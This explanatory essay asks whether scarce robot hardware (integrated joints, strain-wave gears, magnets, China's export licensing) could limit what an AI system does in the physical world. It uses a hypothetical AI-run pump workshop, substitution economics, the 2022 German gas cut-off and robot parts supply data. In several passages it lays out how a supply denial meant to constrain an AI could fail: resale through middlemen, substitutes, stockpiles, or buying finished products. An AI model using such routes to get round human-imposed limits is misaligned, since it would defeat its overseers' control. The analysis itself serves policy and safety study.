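# Whether scarce specialised hardware limits what AI systems can do in the physical world

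## What is the claim, and what is a hardware choke point?

A hardware choke point is a physical input that an activity needs, that few suppliers control, and that nobody can replace in time. The term comes from geography, where a strait or a mountain pass forces all traffic through one narrow place. In robotics, it refers to the motors, gearboxes and magnets that make a machine move, some of which come from a handful of companies. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can design a product or schedule a factory, but it cannot lift anything by itself. If suppliers refused to provide these parts, even a very capable AI system might be unable to act in the physical world.

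Suppose an AI system has a correct plan for assembling a small water pump, down to the tightness of every screw. It has money, a rented workshop and crates of pump parts, but it still needs robot arms. To build them, it needs integrated joints, which are self-contained units that each combine a motor, a gearbox, a position sensor and the electronics that run them. If every company that makes these joints turns down the order, the system may not be able to assemble any pumps, even though its plan is still correct.

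### The argument in four premises

Someone who expects no pumps is relying on four premises:

1. Physical action needs machines or people.
2. The machines need a certain part.
3. A few suppliers can withhold that part.
4. No adequate substitute arrives in time.

All four premises have to be true. Premise 1 is almost a truism, but its last two words matter, because hired workers can assemble pumps with screwdrivers, and refusing to sell robot joints does not stop them.

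Premise 2 needs care because a robot maker's parts list shows what its current design uses, which may be more than the task requires. The American robotics academics Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* that specifications can confuse one supplier's design choices with functional needs. They add that little empirical work has established how much gear looseness or uneven motor torque a robot's control software can compensate for before the robot starts to fail at its task.

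Premise 3 requires more than a short list of makers. Three companies that compete for orders will find it hard to refuse a paying customer for long, unless they agree among themselves or a government makes them refuse. Governments usually do this through export licensing, which allows goods to leave a country only with official permission. China announced such a rule on 30 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*, a Bloomberg report, exporters will need licences from 29 December for some advanced humanoid robots and certain integrated joints. Requiring a licence does not itself block an export, but it lets the Chinese government do so.

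The words "in time" in premise 4 make the argument depend on a deadline. A joint factory that opens in three years is no substitute if the pumps are due in a month, but it defeats the argument if the AI system can wait that long.

### Three outcomes and two causes

"Could not act physically" can mean three different things. On the strictest reading, the system cannot act at all and produces no pumps. On a weaker reading, it acts less well or less efficiently. It builds arms from cheap hobby motors, the arms wobble, some of the pumps leak, and each pump takes twice as long to make. On the third reading, the system can act only on a small scale. It finds six second-hand arms and assembles good pumps with them, but never manages to buy more arms.

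Much of the disagreement comes from the word "adequate" in premise 4. If an adequate substitute must be as good as the original, the premises show only that the pumps will be worse or more expensive. The strict conclusion follows only if premise 4 rules out every substitute that works at all, which is a much stronger claim. Which outcome matters also depends on the task. A limit on scale may be decisive for a manufacturer who plans to make a million pumps, but it won't reassure someone worried about a single act, such as the opening of one valve.

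It also matters whether a part is scarce because of a shortage or a denial. In a shortage, the world makes too few of the part, which affects every buyer. Sellers ration by price and waiting time, so a buyer with enough money can usually get some of the parts. This suggests that a shortage leads to higher costs or a smaller scale rather than no action. Denial is a deliberate refusal to supply chosen buyers, whose money doesn't help them unless a middleman resells the part. A government can end a denial overnight by granting a licence, whereas a shortage lasts until someone has built the factories.

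### Planning, control and the body

A robot that drives a screw depends on three things that are easily confused: planning, control and its body. Planning determines which screw goes where and in what order, and can take seconds or minutes. As the arm meets resistance from the screw, the controller has to read the sensors and correct the force of each motor, often hundreds of times a second. The body is the hardware that carries out those corrections: motors, gears, links, fingers and sensors.

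*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world "through continuous feedback under real-world constraints". The monograph has separate chapters on agents that break a goal into steps, whole-body motor control, and hardware. This separation is useful because competence in one area does not carry over to the others. An AI system may state the right torque for a screw and still be unable to hold that torque when the screwdriver slips. Even with excellent motor control, it could not turn the screw without an arm or similar hardware.

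Makers of robot joints can withhold only the robot's body. A robot may fail at useful work because of its body or for another reason, such as a bad controller, which more joints will not fix. If the world's robots stand idle mainly because their control is poor, a cut in the supply of joints would reduce useful work only slightly today, but by much more once control improved. A count of robots is therefore of little use without some account of what the robots do.

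### How many robots there are, and who uses them

Most robots in factories are industrial machines, typically jointed arms that stand in one place and repeat programmed motions. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the worldwide stock at a record 5 million in 2025, more than double the figure seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, 354,000 (59%) of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500. IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which draws on the same IFR report, electronics firms in China installed 96,400 of the new robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. IFR (2026) also counted almost 250,000 wheeled and other service robots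 for professional use shipped in 2025, with transport and logistics the leading use.

These machines form an installed base, meaning equipment already in use, which a later cut in supply does not remove. The stock equals roughly eight years of installations at the 2025 rate. If every joint maker stopped selling, the arms already in factories would keep working until they wore out or ran short of spares. But not all of them would be available to an AI system. An arm that welds car doors does nothing else until someone with access to it changes its program and tools. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) treats industrial robots as "persistent cyber-physical action capacity" and does not call them full autonomous agents.

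There are far fewer humanoid robots. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The nine-month total is less than 1% of the number of industrial robots in use. Estimates also vary. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted over 22,000. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, put the number at about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). That exceeds Counterpoint's world total for nine months.

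Part of the spread probably comes from differing definitions. IFR counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in places designed for people, even if it has no legs. Excluding consumer and military models, IFR found that only about 7,000 were sold in 2025, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

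The counts agree much more closely on China's lead. Bloomberg reported in November that Chinese manufacturers shipped 97% of humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, but it didn't name the source of the data. Smart Analytics Global put their share at a little over 97% for the first half. Buyers were less concentrated in China. According to figures from another research firm, IDC, reported in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*, Chinese manufacturers shipped over 95% of the first-half total, and customers in China bought 78% of that total. All these figures count finished robots, not the parts inside them, and Chinese assemblers still buy some precision components from Japan and Europe.

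Few of these humanoids do factory work. According to IDC (2026), more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, while manufacturing and logistics had only early pilots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* reports a combined share above 60% for entertainment, performance, data production and research in the first half of 2026, and about 19% for service and guidance. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, sells 74% of its humanoids to universities, research institutions and individual developers, and 9% for industrial applications, according to figures that Bethel and colleagues cite. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

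Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of first-half shipments to "industrial and commercial applications", which seems to contradict this, but the two sets of categories probably differ. For example, a robot that a shopping centre hires to dance could count as entertainment in one and as commercial in the other.

The mix of roles is also shifting. Service and guide roles accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. ITHome reports that the Chinese maker UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target to 5,000 for the Walker S, a line aimed mainly at car and electronics plants. Counterpoint still describes humanoid deployments in factories and warehouses as proofs of concept and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

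### What holds robotics back: two camps

People who follow the industry disagree about why robots are not more numerous and useful, and some blame the parts. Nate Evans, a manufacturing executive, argues that actuators are in short supply. An actuator turns energy into motion; in an electric robot it is usually a motor with its gearing and electronics. Evans says that few qualified manufacturers make them and that new capacity takes years. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* relays his argument and notes that he has a stake in it, since he heads the AI business of MISUMI, a components supplier. The article extends the argument to the rare-earth magnets inside the motors, most of which depend on processing in China. It also cites a McKinsey finding that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's materials. That figure is weaker evidence of a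 shortage than it looks, because an expensive part can still be easy to buy.

Evans describes a shortage, whereas Bethel and colleagues describe suppliers withholding components from American buyers, which has already happened during unrelated geopolitical disputes. Their list of "true chokepoints" includes motors and actuators, drives, computing hardware, sensors, precision gearing, wiring harnesses and batteries. These make up most of a robot, and it is hard to believe that every item meets the strict definition of an input that few suppliers control and nobody can replace in time. They propose domestic production at globally competitive prices, which suggests that part of what they call a choke point is a difference in cost. They too have an interest, as researchers asking for federal investment in their field.

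The other camp starts from that difference in cost. *Sinew*, an essay in The Body Problem, a newsletter on robotics and governance, rejects the common comparison with advanced computer chips. It argues that American factories do not make leading-edge chips but do make precision grinding machines, and that the dominant maker of strain-wave gears, the compact gearboxes in many robot joints, has plants in Japan, Germany and the United States. On this account, America lacks volume. It installed about 34,200 industrial robots in 2024 against China's 295,000, and a company that builds 150 humanoids a year cannot justify its own supplier network. Tesla reportedly buys actuator assemblies for its humanoid from Chinese firms because they are cheaper, faster and already at scale, while the alternatives in allied countries are still scaling up. The essay concedes that access to the most precise ball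 screws and some types of gearbox remains a problem. It also predates China's licensing rule, which makes the availability of certain Chinese joints a government decision rather than a commercial one.

A variant of this second view puts the limit in software. World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports IDC's view that competition among humanoid makers is moving from structure, hardware specifications and motion performance towards understanding of the physical world, task planning, manipulation and continual learning. Where companies compete does not prove where the bottleneck lies, but the sales figures lend the software view some support, because buyers who already had robots were still working on how to control them. Bieller said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, and that their buyers were research institutions or companies using them to generate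 data for better AI models.

Both camps mostly describe a market in which buyers can get parts at some price, while the argument about AI systems concerns a buyer who cannot get them at any price. A part that limits nobody while it is on open sale can become the limit once its makers stop selling it, so evidence that cost or software holds robotics back today does not refute premise 3 or premise 4. Evidence of tight supply does not establish them either, because waiting for joints is different from being refused them. Smart Analytics Global's count of first-half humanoid shipments more than tripled in a year. That growth is hard to reconcile with a severe world shortage of joints, at least for Chinese firms with suppliers nearby, but it is poor evidence about a customer those suppliers turn away.

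## When does losing one input stop an activity?

Losing an input stops an activity only when several conditions hold at once. For the pump workshop and its robot joints, there are six:

1. The joints are essential. If people can assemble the pumps by hand, losing the robots affects only cost and speed.
2. Few suppliers make them. If fifty companies do, a buyer whom one company refuses can go to the next.
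3. The suppliers act together. If one of three makers keeps selling, it picks up the others' customers, and the buyer faces a queue or a higher price.
4. Substitutes are poor. If a cheap motor does most of the job, the workshop makes worse pumps or makes them more slowly.
5. Stocks are short. A workshop with spare joints on the shelf carries on until it runs out, which may be long enough to find something else.
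6. Someone can police resale. Otherwise a middleman buys joints and passes them on, usually in small numbers and at a markup.

If any condition fails, the workshop can still make some pumps, at least for a while, and how many depends on which condition fails. With only a few smuggled joints it can make only a few pumps, while a good substitute may leave it hardly worse off. A denial needs all six conditions, but a shortage can harm the workshop even if suppliers don't coordinate and nobody polices resale.

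### How far output falls

Economists combine essentialness and the quality of substitutes in one number, the elasticity of substitution. It describes how easily other inputs replace a missing one, and zero means not at all. The standard formula that uses it is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·x^r + (1−a)·z^r]^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s

- Y is output.
- x is the amount of the input at risk.
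- z is the amount of everything else, such as labour, buildings and other parts.
- a is the input's share of total cost in normal times.
- s is the elasticity of substitution.
- r is s in a form that suits the algebra. It equals −9 when s is 0.1 and −1 when s is 0.5.

Y, x and z are measured relative to their normal levels, so each equals 1 before the cut. "Constant" means that s stays the same however much of the input is lost.

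If an activity loses half of an input that makes up 1% of its costs, and keeps all its other inputs, output falls to about 82% of normal when the elasticity s is 0.1. In this case x^r is 0.5 to the power −9, which is 512. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 5.12, and adding 0.99 for the other inputs gives 6.11. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.82. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and deeper cuts.

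| Elasticity (s) | Half lost | 90% lost | 99% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

When the elasticity s is 0, output falls in proportion to the missing input, however little that input costs. Economists call this Leontief production. A little flexibility greatly reduces the loss when the cut is moderate. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) work through a 20% cut in an input that makes up 1% of costs. Output falls by 20% at s = 0 but by only 2.7% at s = 0.05. The same flexibility helps little when the cut is deep. If 90% of the input disappears, output falls to about 13% of normal at s = 0.05, compared with 10% at s = 0.

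Losing an input completely reduces output to zero whenever s is 1 or less. Below 1, r is negative, so x^r and the bracketed sum grow without limit as x approaches zero. Raising that sum to the negative power 1/r brings output to zero. At s = 1, the formula becomes x^a·z^(1−a), which is also zero when x is zero. Above 1, r is positive and the missing input's term drops out of the sum, so a total loss at s = 2 reduces output by only 2%.

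These zeros depend on the elasticity s staying constant as the input falls to zero, which is a strong assumption. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) concede in *What if?* that the elasticity is hard to estimate from data, especially for large changes in the mix of inputs. The formula also stops applying if a robot maker redesigns its arm to do without the part.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines x. If x means joints from one country, s may be well above 1, because joints from elsewhere are close substitutes, but if x means anything that can turn a robot's elbow, s is close to zero. Mancur Olson's *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a history of British food supplies in three wars, relies on this distinction. People cannot live without food, but Britain could manage without much of its imported food because farmers ploughed up pasture and people ate more grain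 and less meat. People who disagree about whether a robot part is a choke point are often disagreeing about how broadly to define the part.

Cost share also matters, except at s = 0. The table's 1% share might be realistic for a special bearing or a magnet, but not for the actuators as a group, which McKinsey put at roughly half of a humanoid's material cost. With a cost share of one half and s at 0.5, losing half of the input cuts output to 67%, and losing 90% cuts it to 18%, compared with 99% and 92% in the table.

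### Cheap inputs with large effects

Hulten's theorem, an older result in economics, suggests that cheap inputs can't matter much. It applies to a perfectly competitive economy, in which no firm can influence prices. If one industry becomes slightly less efficient, total output falls by that loss of efficiency multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). For an industry with sales worth 2% of GDP, a 1% loss of efficiency reduces total output by 0.02%.

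The theorem holds for small disturbances. In a large disturbance, the share changes because buyers who cannot do without the input bid up its price. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, gives the example of oil, whose sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 after a series of supply shocks. A shock of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, calculate that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the decade's oil shocks on world output.

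A part's normal price is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would do. Spending on the part during a supply cut is a better guide, because buyers should spend a rapidly growing share of their budgets on it if it is hard to replace. This test works for general shortages but can fail when only one buyer is cut off. The other buyers then have more to share, so the market price may stay flat or even fall while the excluded buyer gets nothing.

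Losing a few suppliers out of many usually raises costs rather than stopping work. Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lost 1% of their suppliers, their unit costs rose by about 0.3%. These losses were ordinary exits by individual firms, which differ from a coordinated refusal by every maker of one part.

### Time and stocks

The elasticity, s, rises with time. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but Moll and his co-authors record a German case in which the switch happened. On the first day, the AI system in the pump workshop can do little more than change the schedule. Within weeks, it might adapt the arm to a different joint and rewrite the control software. Within a year or two, it might have a new arm design, or another company might have opened a joint factory. If s rises from 0.1 to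 0.5 over that period, a workshop with half its normal supply of a 1% input goes from 82% of normal output to 99%.

Stocks can cover some of the wait for a substitute. Suppose a factory holds three months' supply of a part and then loses 70% of its deliveries. If it keeps working at the normal rate, it uses 0.7 months' supply from stock each month, so the stock lasts 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3 months. If a substitute takes 18 months to arrive, the factory then spends nearly 14 months with 30% of its normal supply. To work at the normal rate for all 18 months, it would need to start with 12.6 months' supply in stock.

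The factory would do better to ration from the start. Its stock and reduced deliveries together cover 8.4 months of normal use, so spreading them over the 18 months gives it 47% of the usual rate. For an input with a 1% cost share and s at 0.1, steady rationing keeps output at about 77% of normal. If the factory instead works normally until the stock runs out and then relies on 30% of its usual supply, its output averages about 62%. But managers can only ration well if they recognise the cut early and have some idea of how long it will last.

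This calculation fits materials that a process uses up, such as gas in a furnace or magnets going into new motors. A working robot keeps using the same joints until they wear out. If joints last ten years, a fleet of constant size replaces a tenth of them each year, so a 70% cut in deliveries disables only about 7% of the fleet in the first year. The same cut would immediately affect a company trying to build its first robots.

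### Who has the power to refuse

Research on the supplier side mostly concerns states. It builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that unequal dependence on trade gives political power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on choke points in the AI supply chain, summarises how a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence it has created. Hirschman also designed an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, a forerunner of the one competition authorities use today. Concentrated trade doesn't necessarily endanger a country, however. A country may safely buy all its tinsel from one neighbour because it can easily do without tinsel.

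The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman shifted attention from trade shares to networks with their 2019 work on "weaponised interdependence". *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) describes the two effects they identified. A state that controls a hub can deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). For robot parts, watching may matter as much as denying access, because a supplier that sees who orders what has a better chance of catching resale. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* objects that Farrell and Newman have no theory of how outside pressure passes through the target's own systems to produce a result. Their argument can be used to identify who is able to refuse supply, but not to estimate how many pumps the workshop would lose.

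In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant country's power over a foreign firm as the gap between the firm's profits with access to that country's inputs and its profits without them, after it has rearranged its purchases as best it can. This gap limits what the country can demand, because the firm will accept being cut off if obeying would cost it more.

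Power measured this way rises steeply as control approaches 100%. If a country that controls a share w of the foreign supply of an input withholds it, the price index of the foreign supply rises by a factor of [1/(1−w)]^(1/(σ−1)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of the input. At 100% control, the price becomes infinite. For goods, Clayton and his co-authors set σ at 6, so losing a supplier with 90% control makes foreign supply about 1.6 times as expensive, and losing one with 99% control makes it about 2.5 times as expensive. For financial services, where they set σ at 1.78, the factors are about 19 and 366.

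Control also depends on allies, so the paper estimates power for coalitions as well as for the United States and China alone. The American coalition often controls more than 80% or 90% of a target country's foreign financial services, partly because institutions such as SWIFT, the Belgian payments-messaging cooperative, could join an American threat. Almost all of China's power comes from manufactured goods. One ally that keeps selling can undo much of this power, because it moves the buyer back down the steep part of the curve.

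A dominant country can also influence sellers other than its own through secondary sanctions, which make third parties choose between dealing with the target and dealing with the sanctioning country. A middleman who earns little from reselling joints would probably stop in order to keep access to American banks. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, explain why a government can apply such pressure to private firms at little cost. A firm deciding whether to comply weighs only its own costs, which may be far below what its compliance is worth to the government applying the pressure.

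Dependence also results partly from policy. In the fragmentation paper, a dominant country may sell its exports cheaply to keep foreign rivals from reaching an efficient size, which makes a later threat to withhold them more effective. Other countries respond by subsidising alternatives at home. When the dominant country controls nearly all of the supply, even a minor second source removes much of its power, so a country that uses a choke point too often can lose it.

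The economists calculated these estimates with a model, using 2019 trade and production data and assumed values for elasticities, and did not observe actual cut-offs. Their main calculation puts everything except finance into a single category, so it cannot show whether one type of gearbox is a choke point. It covers the medium run, when buyers have had time to adjust, and probably understates the damage in the first weeks. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) adds that the theory takes the ability to inflict damage as given rather than tracing it to the structure of the trade network.

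The aim of a refusal may also differ. A coercing state wants the target to give in and carry on trading, so it has a reason to settle. A supplier that wants to keep an AI system from acting at all would gain nothing from concessions, and it would have to keep refusing.

### The German gas dispute

In 2022, Germany became a public test of how much damage losing one important input does. It had been getting about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and eight co-authors published a forecast of the effects of losing all Russian energy. They argued that Germany could get oil and coal elsewhere, but that gas users outside the power sector would face a shortfall of about 30%. Assuming an elasticity of 0.1, deliberately set below most published estimates, they calculated a loss of 2.2% of GDP. A more detailed model of supply chains,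 based on Baqaee and Farhi's work, gave a loss of less than 1%. Their published range was 0.5% to 3%.

Industry and the government rejected this. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemicals company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at between 6% and 12% of GDP. Much of the fear was about cascades, in which a lack of gas would stop glass production and a lack of glass would then stop the production of medicine bottles. Such a cascade is the recipe case, with an elasticity of zero at every link in the chain.

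Germany chose to keep buying Russian gas, but Russia cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll and Schularick, two of the original forecasters, later reviewed the outcome with Zachmann. From July 2022 to March 2023, German gas consumption was 20% below its average for the same months of 2019 to 2021. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by close to 20%, but other industrial production declined only slightly, and the three economists found no sign of substantial cascades.

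Several of the six conditions were not met. Other suppliers did not join Russia in refusing to supply gas, and extra imports from Norway, the United States and elsewhere made up for a loss equal to 33% of earlier consumption. Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas until December, so most of its liquefied gas came through neighbours such as Belgium and the Netherlands, and Russia could not stop them from passing it on. Companies also imported products that take a lot of gas to make. BASF, for example, cut ammonia production at its main German plant, increased it at its plants abroad, including in the United States, and bought some ammonia from other producers.

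Stored gas helped as well, though perhaps less than people thought at the time. Critics of an early embargo said Germany survived the winter only because it had stored Russian gas between April and August. Those imports came to about 100 terawatt-hours, and storage still held about 160 when the winter ended. Moll and his co-authors conclude that a cut-off on 1 April would have left storage about 25% full instead of 65%. They hold consumption and other imports constant, and acknowledge that an earlier cut-off would probably have raised prices and costs.

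The result counts strongly against the most alarming forecasts, but it cannot confirm the lower ones precisely. The loss caused by the cut-off is the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without it, which nobody observed. A loss of 12% would mean that the German economy would otherwise have grown by around 12%, which is absurd, but a loss of 1% is much harder to tell from one of 3%. Gas spending rose from about 1% to 4% of national expenditure, in line with a scenario for which the forecasters' method gave a loss of about 1%. But the forecasters were judging their own forecast, and their method left out an important effect, the fall in employment when households facing high energy bills spend less on other things.

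Tarek Hassan, an economist whom the Brookings Institution invited to comment, agreed that the forecast had proved correct. But in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), he stressed that such predictions assume governments let users face market prices. Germany mostly did, paying households and firms a lump sum based on their past use instead of capping the price of gas, so anyone who saved a unit of gas still saved its full market price. Weather accounted for less than 13% of the gas savings in 2022.

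The German gas case is a limited guide to robot parts for two reasons. German users had to absorb a moderate cut, about 20% after new imports, and the formula gives very different results for a 90% cut. The case also concerns a whole economy, which can substitute more easily than an individual plant can. Moll and his co-authors accept that industrialists who saw no alternative to gas may have been right about their own equipment. The economy adapted because other plants, other products and other countries made up for the lost production.

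An AI system with one workshop is more like the single plant, but it may still be able to do what BASF did and buy a product further down the supply chain. If it cannot get joints, it can look for finished robots or, failing that, order finished pumps. China's new licensing rule restricts the purchase of finished robots but does not stop the system from ordering pumps.

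## Which parts does a robot need in order to move, and who makes them?

An electric robot moves by turning its joints. Suppose the arm in the pump workshop has to lift a metal housing off the bench, which means bending its elbow by 30 degrees and then holding still. Six things happen in the elbow:

1. The on-board computer works out the motion and sends the joint a target, such as an angle or a torque (a turning force).
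2. The drive electronics feed current into the motor's copper coils, switching from coil to coil at the right moments.
3. The coils act as electromagnets. They pull on permanent magnets in the motor's rotor, and the rotor spins.
4. A reducer converts this fast, weak spin into a slow, strong turn of the forearm.
5. Bearings carry the load and keep the moving parts in line.
6. A position sensor, or encoder, measures the elbow's angle, and in some joints a force sensor measures how hard the arm is pushing. The electronics compare these readings with the target and correct the current.

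An arm bolted to the floor takes its power from the mains, while a humanoid carries a battery.

Some humanoid joints push instead of turning. The motor in these joints drives a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft inside a nut with small threaded rollers between the two. When either the shaft or the nut spins, the other moves in a straight line. Designers favour roller screws for thighs and other places that take heavy loads and shocks.

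A joint usually doesn't work if any one of these parts is missing. Spare motors can't replace a missing encoder, so the elasticity of substitution between different parts of a joint is close to zero. It may still be high between encoders from different makers.

Some types of robot need many more motors than others. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists 20 to 30 or more actuators for a humanoid, six or seven motors for an industrial arm and two to four drive motors for a wheeled warehouse robot. These motors are not interchangeable, but if they were, a stock of 120 would equip four to six humanoids, 17 to 20 arms or 30 to 60 wheeled robots. A buyer with few parts can therefore get more robots by choosing arms or wheeled machines over humanoids.

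### Torque, gearing and weight

Electric motors spin fast but turn weakly. A reducer trades speed for torque:

output torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

Engineers measure torque in newton-metres (N·m). One newton-metre is roughly the torque that a 100-gram weight exerts at the end of a horizontal one-metre bar. Suppose the elbow motor produces 0.5 N·m at 3,000 turns a minute, and the reducer has a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 75%. The elbow then gets 0.5 × 100 × 0.75, or 37.5 N·m, at 30 turns a minute. That is enough to hold about 7.5 kg at the end of a half-metre forearm, not counting the forearm's own weight.

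A large motor could produce 37.5 N·m without gears, but it would be much heavier. The relevant measure is torque density, the torque a joint delivers per kilogram of its own mass. If the geared elbow weighs 1.5 kg, its torque density is 25 N·m per kilogram. Weight matters because each joint has to carry the joints beyond it. An extra kilogram at the elbow, 30 centimetres from the shoulder, adds about 3 N·m to the load on the shoulder when the arm is horizontal. The shoulder then needs a stronger motor, and a humanoid's hips and knees have to carry the added weight at both joints. An arm bolted to a bench can use heavier parts, at least near its base.

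The strain-wave gear is popular because it packs a high ratio into a small, light unit. It has three main parts:

- The circular spline is a rigid ring with teeth on the inside, for example 202 of them.
- The flexspline is a thin, flexible steel cup that sits inside the ring and has slightly fewer teeth on its outside, for example 200.
- The wave generator is an oval plug inside the cup, which the motor turns.

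The oval plug stretches the cup so that the cup's teeth mesh with the ring at two opposite points. As the plug turns, these points travel round the ring. With each full turn of the motor, the cup falls behind the ring by two of its 200 teeth, or a hundredth of a turn, so the gear ratio is 100. Because many teeth mesh at once, there is almost no looseness (backlash) when the joint changes direction.

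The same design makes the gear hard to manufacture. The steel cup must bend twice with every turn of the motor, or 6,000 times a minute in the elbow example, without cracking. Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, say that the parts need precision to the micron, a thousandth of a millimetre, which most machine shops cannot achieve.

Larger joints often use another type of precision gearbox, the rotary vector (RV) reducer, which is heavier but withstands bigger loads. Industrial arms typically have RV reducers near the base and strain-wave gears in the wrist.

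### What the parts cost and who makes them

The parts for one humanoid typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. That article is also the original source of the 40% to 60% estimate for actuators, and it rates the risk that supply of each part will not keep up as production grows.

The table combines these figures with estimates of factory capacity from McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. Many of the makers' names come from *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025) and *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025), two surveys by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The 40% to 60% is the combined figure for all parts marked "in actuators".

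| Part | Share of cost | Leading makers or countries | Risk of a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and control | 10–15% | Nvidia (US) | High, because of integration and safety certification |
| Drive electronics | in actuators | China 30% of capacity, Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | Low |
| Motors | in actuators | Maxon (Switzerland), Faulhaber (Germany), Kollmorgen (US), Moons' (China) | Low |
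| Magnets | in actuators | China about 90% of capacity | High |
| Strain-wave gears | in actuators | Harmonic Drive (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | High |
| Roller screws | in actuators | SKF (Sweden), Rollvis and GSA (Switzerland) | High |
| Precision bearings | in actuators | China 40% of capacity, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Low for standard types |
| Encoders | in actuators | China 40% of capacity, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | Medium |
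| Sensing, including force sensors | 10–20% | ATI (US) and OnRobot (Denmark) for force sensors | High for force and touch, low for cameras |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL (China), LG and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Low |
| Frame | 5–10% | Many | Not rated separately |

Other estimates of the actuators' share differ mainly in what they count. IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers*, a column by the investor Nikhil Choudhary, puts actuators and gearboxes at 35% to 40% and lists precision motion components separately at 5% to 10%. The combined 40% to 50% is within McKinsey's range, but this is weak evidence for that range because the column credits its figures to McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, and they cover industrial robots in general. Hyundai Mobis, a Korean car-parts maker that is developing actuators for the humanoid company Boston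 Dynamics, puts the actuators' share at over 60%.

Factories already make the low-risk parts (motors, power electronics and battery cells) in huge numbers for electric cars, so robot makers can adapt existing products. McKinsey finds no such advantage for force sensors, which need slow individual calibration.

Most humanoid makers can buy a suitable computer module, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, which is far smaller than the data-centre chips that train AI models. They also have some choice of supplier. Casado and Neuberger note that Unitree's G1 humanoid runs on a chip from the Chinese company Rockchip. The hard part is getting the computer to safely coordinate 20 to 40 main actuators, often about a thousand times a second.

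Who makes a robot's motors depends heavily on the type of motor. Three Western companies, Maxon, Faulhaber and the American firm Portescap, hold more than 70% of the world market for coreless motors, the small, smooth-running type found in robot fingers. Many more companies make the larger motors used in knees and shoulders.

### How dominant is Harmonic Drive?

People who call the strain-wave gear a choke point usually cite the market share of Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company behind the trade name. Their figures vary widely:

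- Cheung's article and The Body Problem both give about 85%. Both took it from HDIN Research, a market-research firm, so they amount to one estimate.
- Cheung's testimony, eight months before his article, gave 80%.
- *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* gives 95% for Harmonic Drive and another company, Sumitomo, together.
- IndustryWeek gives about 70% for Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, the leading maker of RV reducers, and credits ResearchInChina, another market-research firm.
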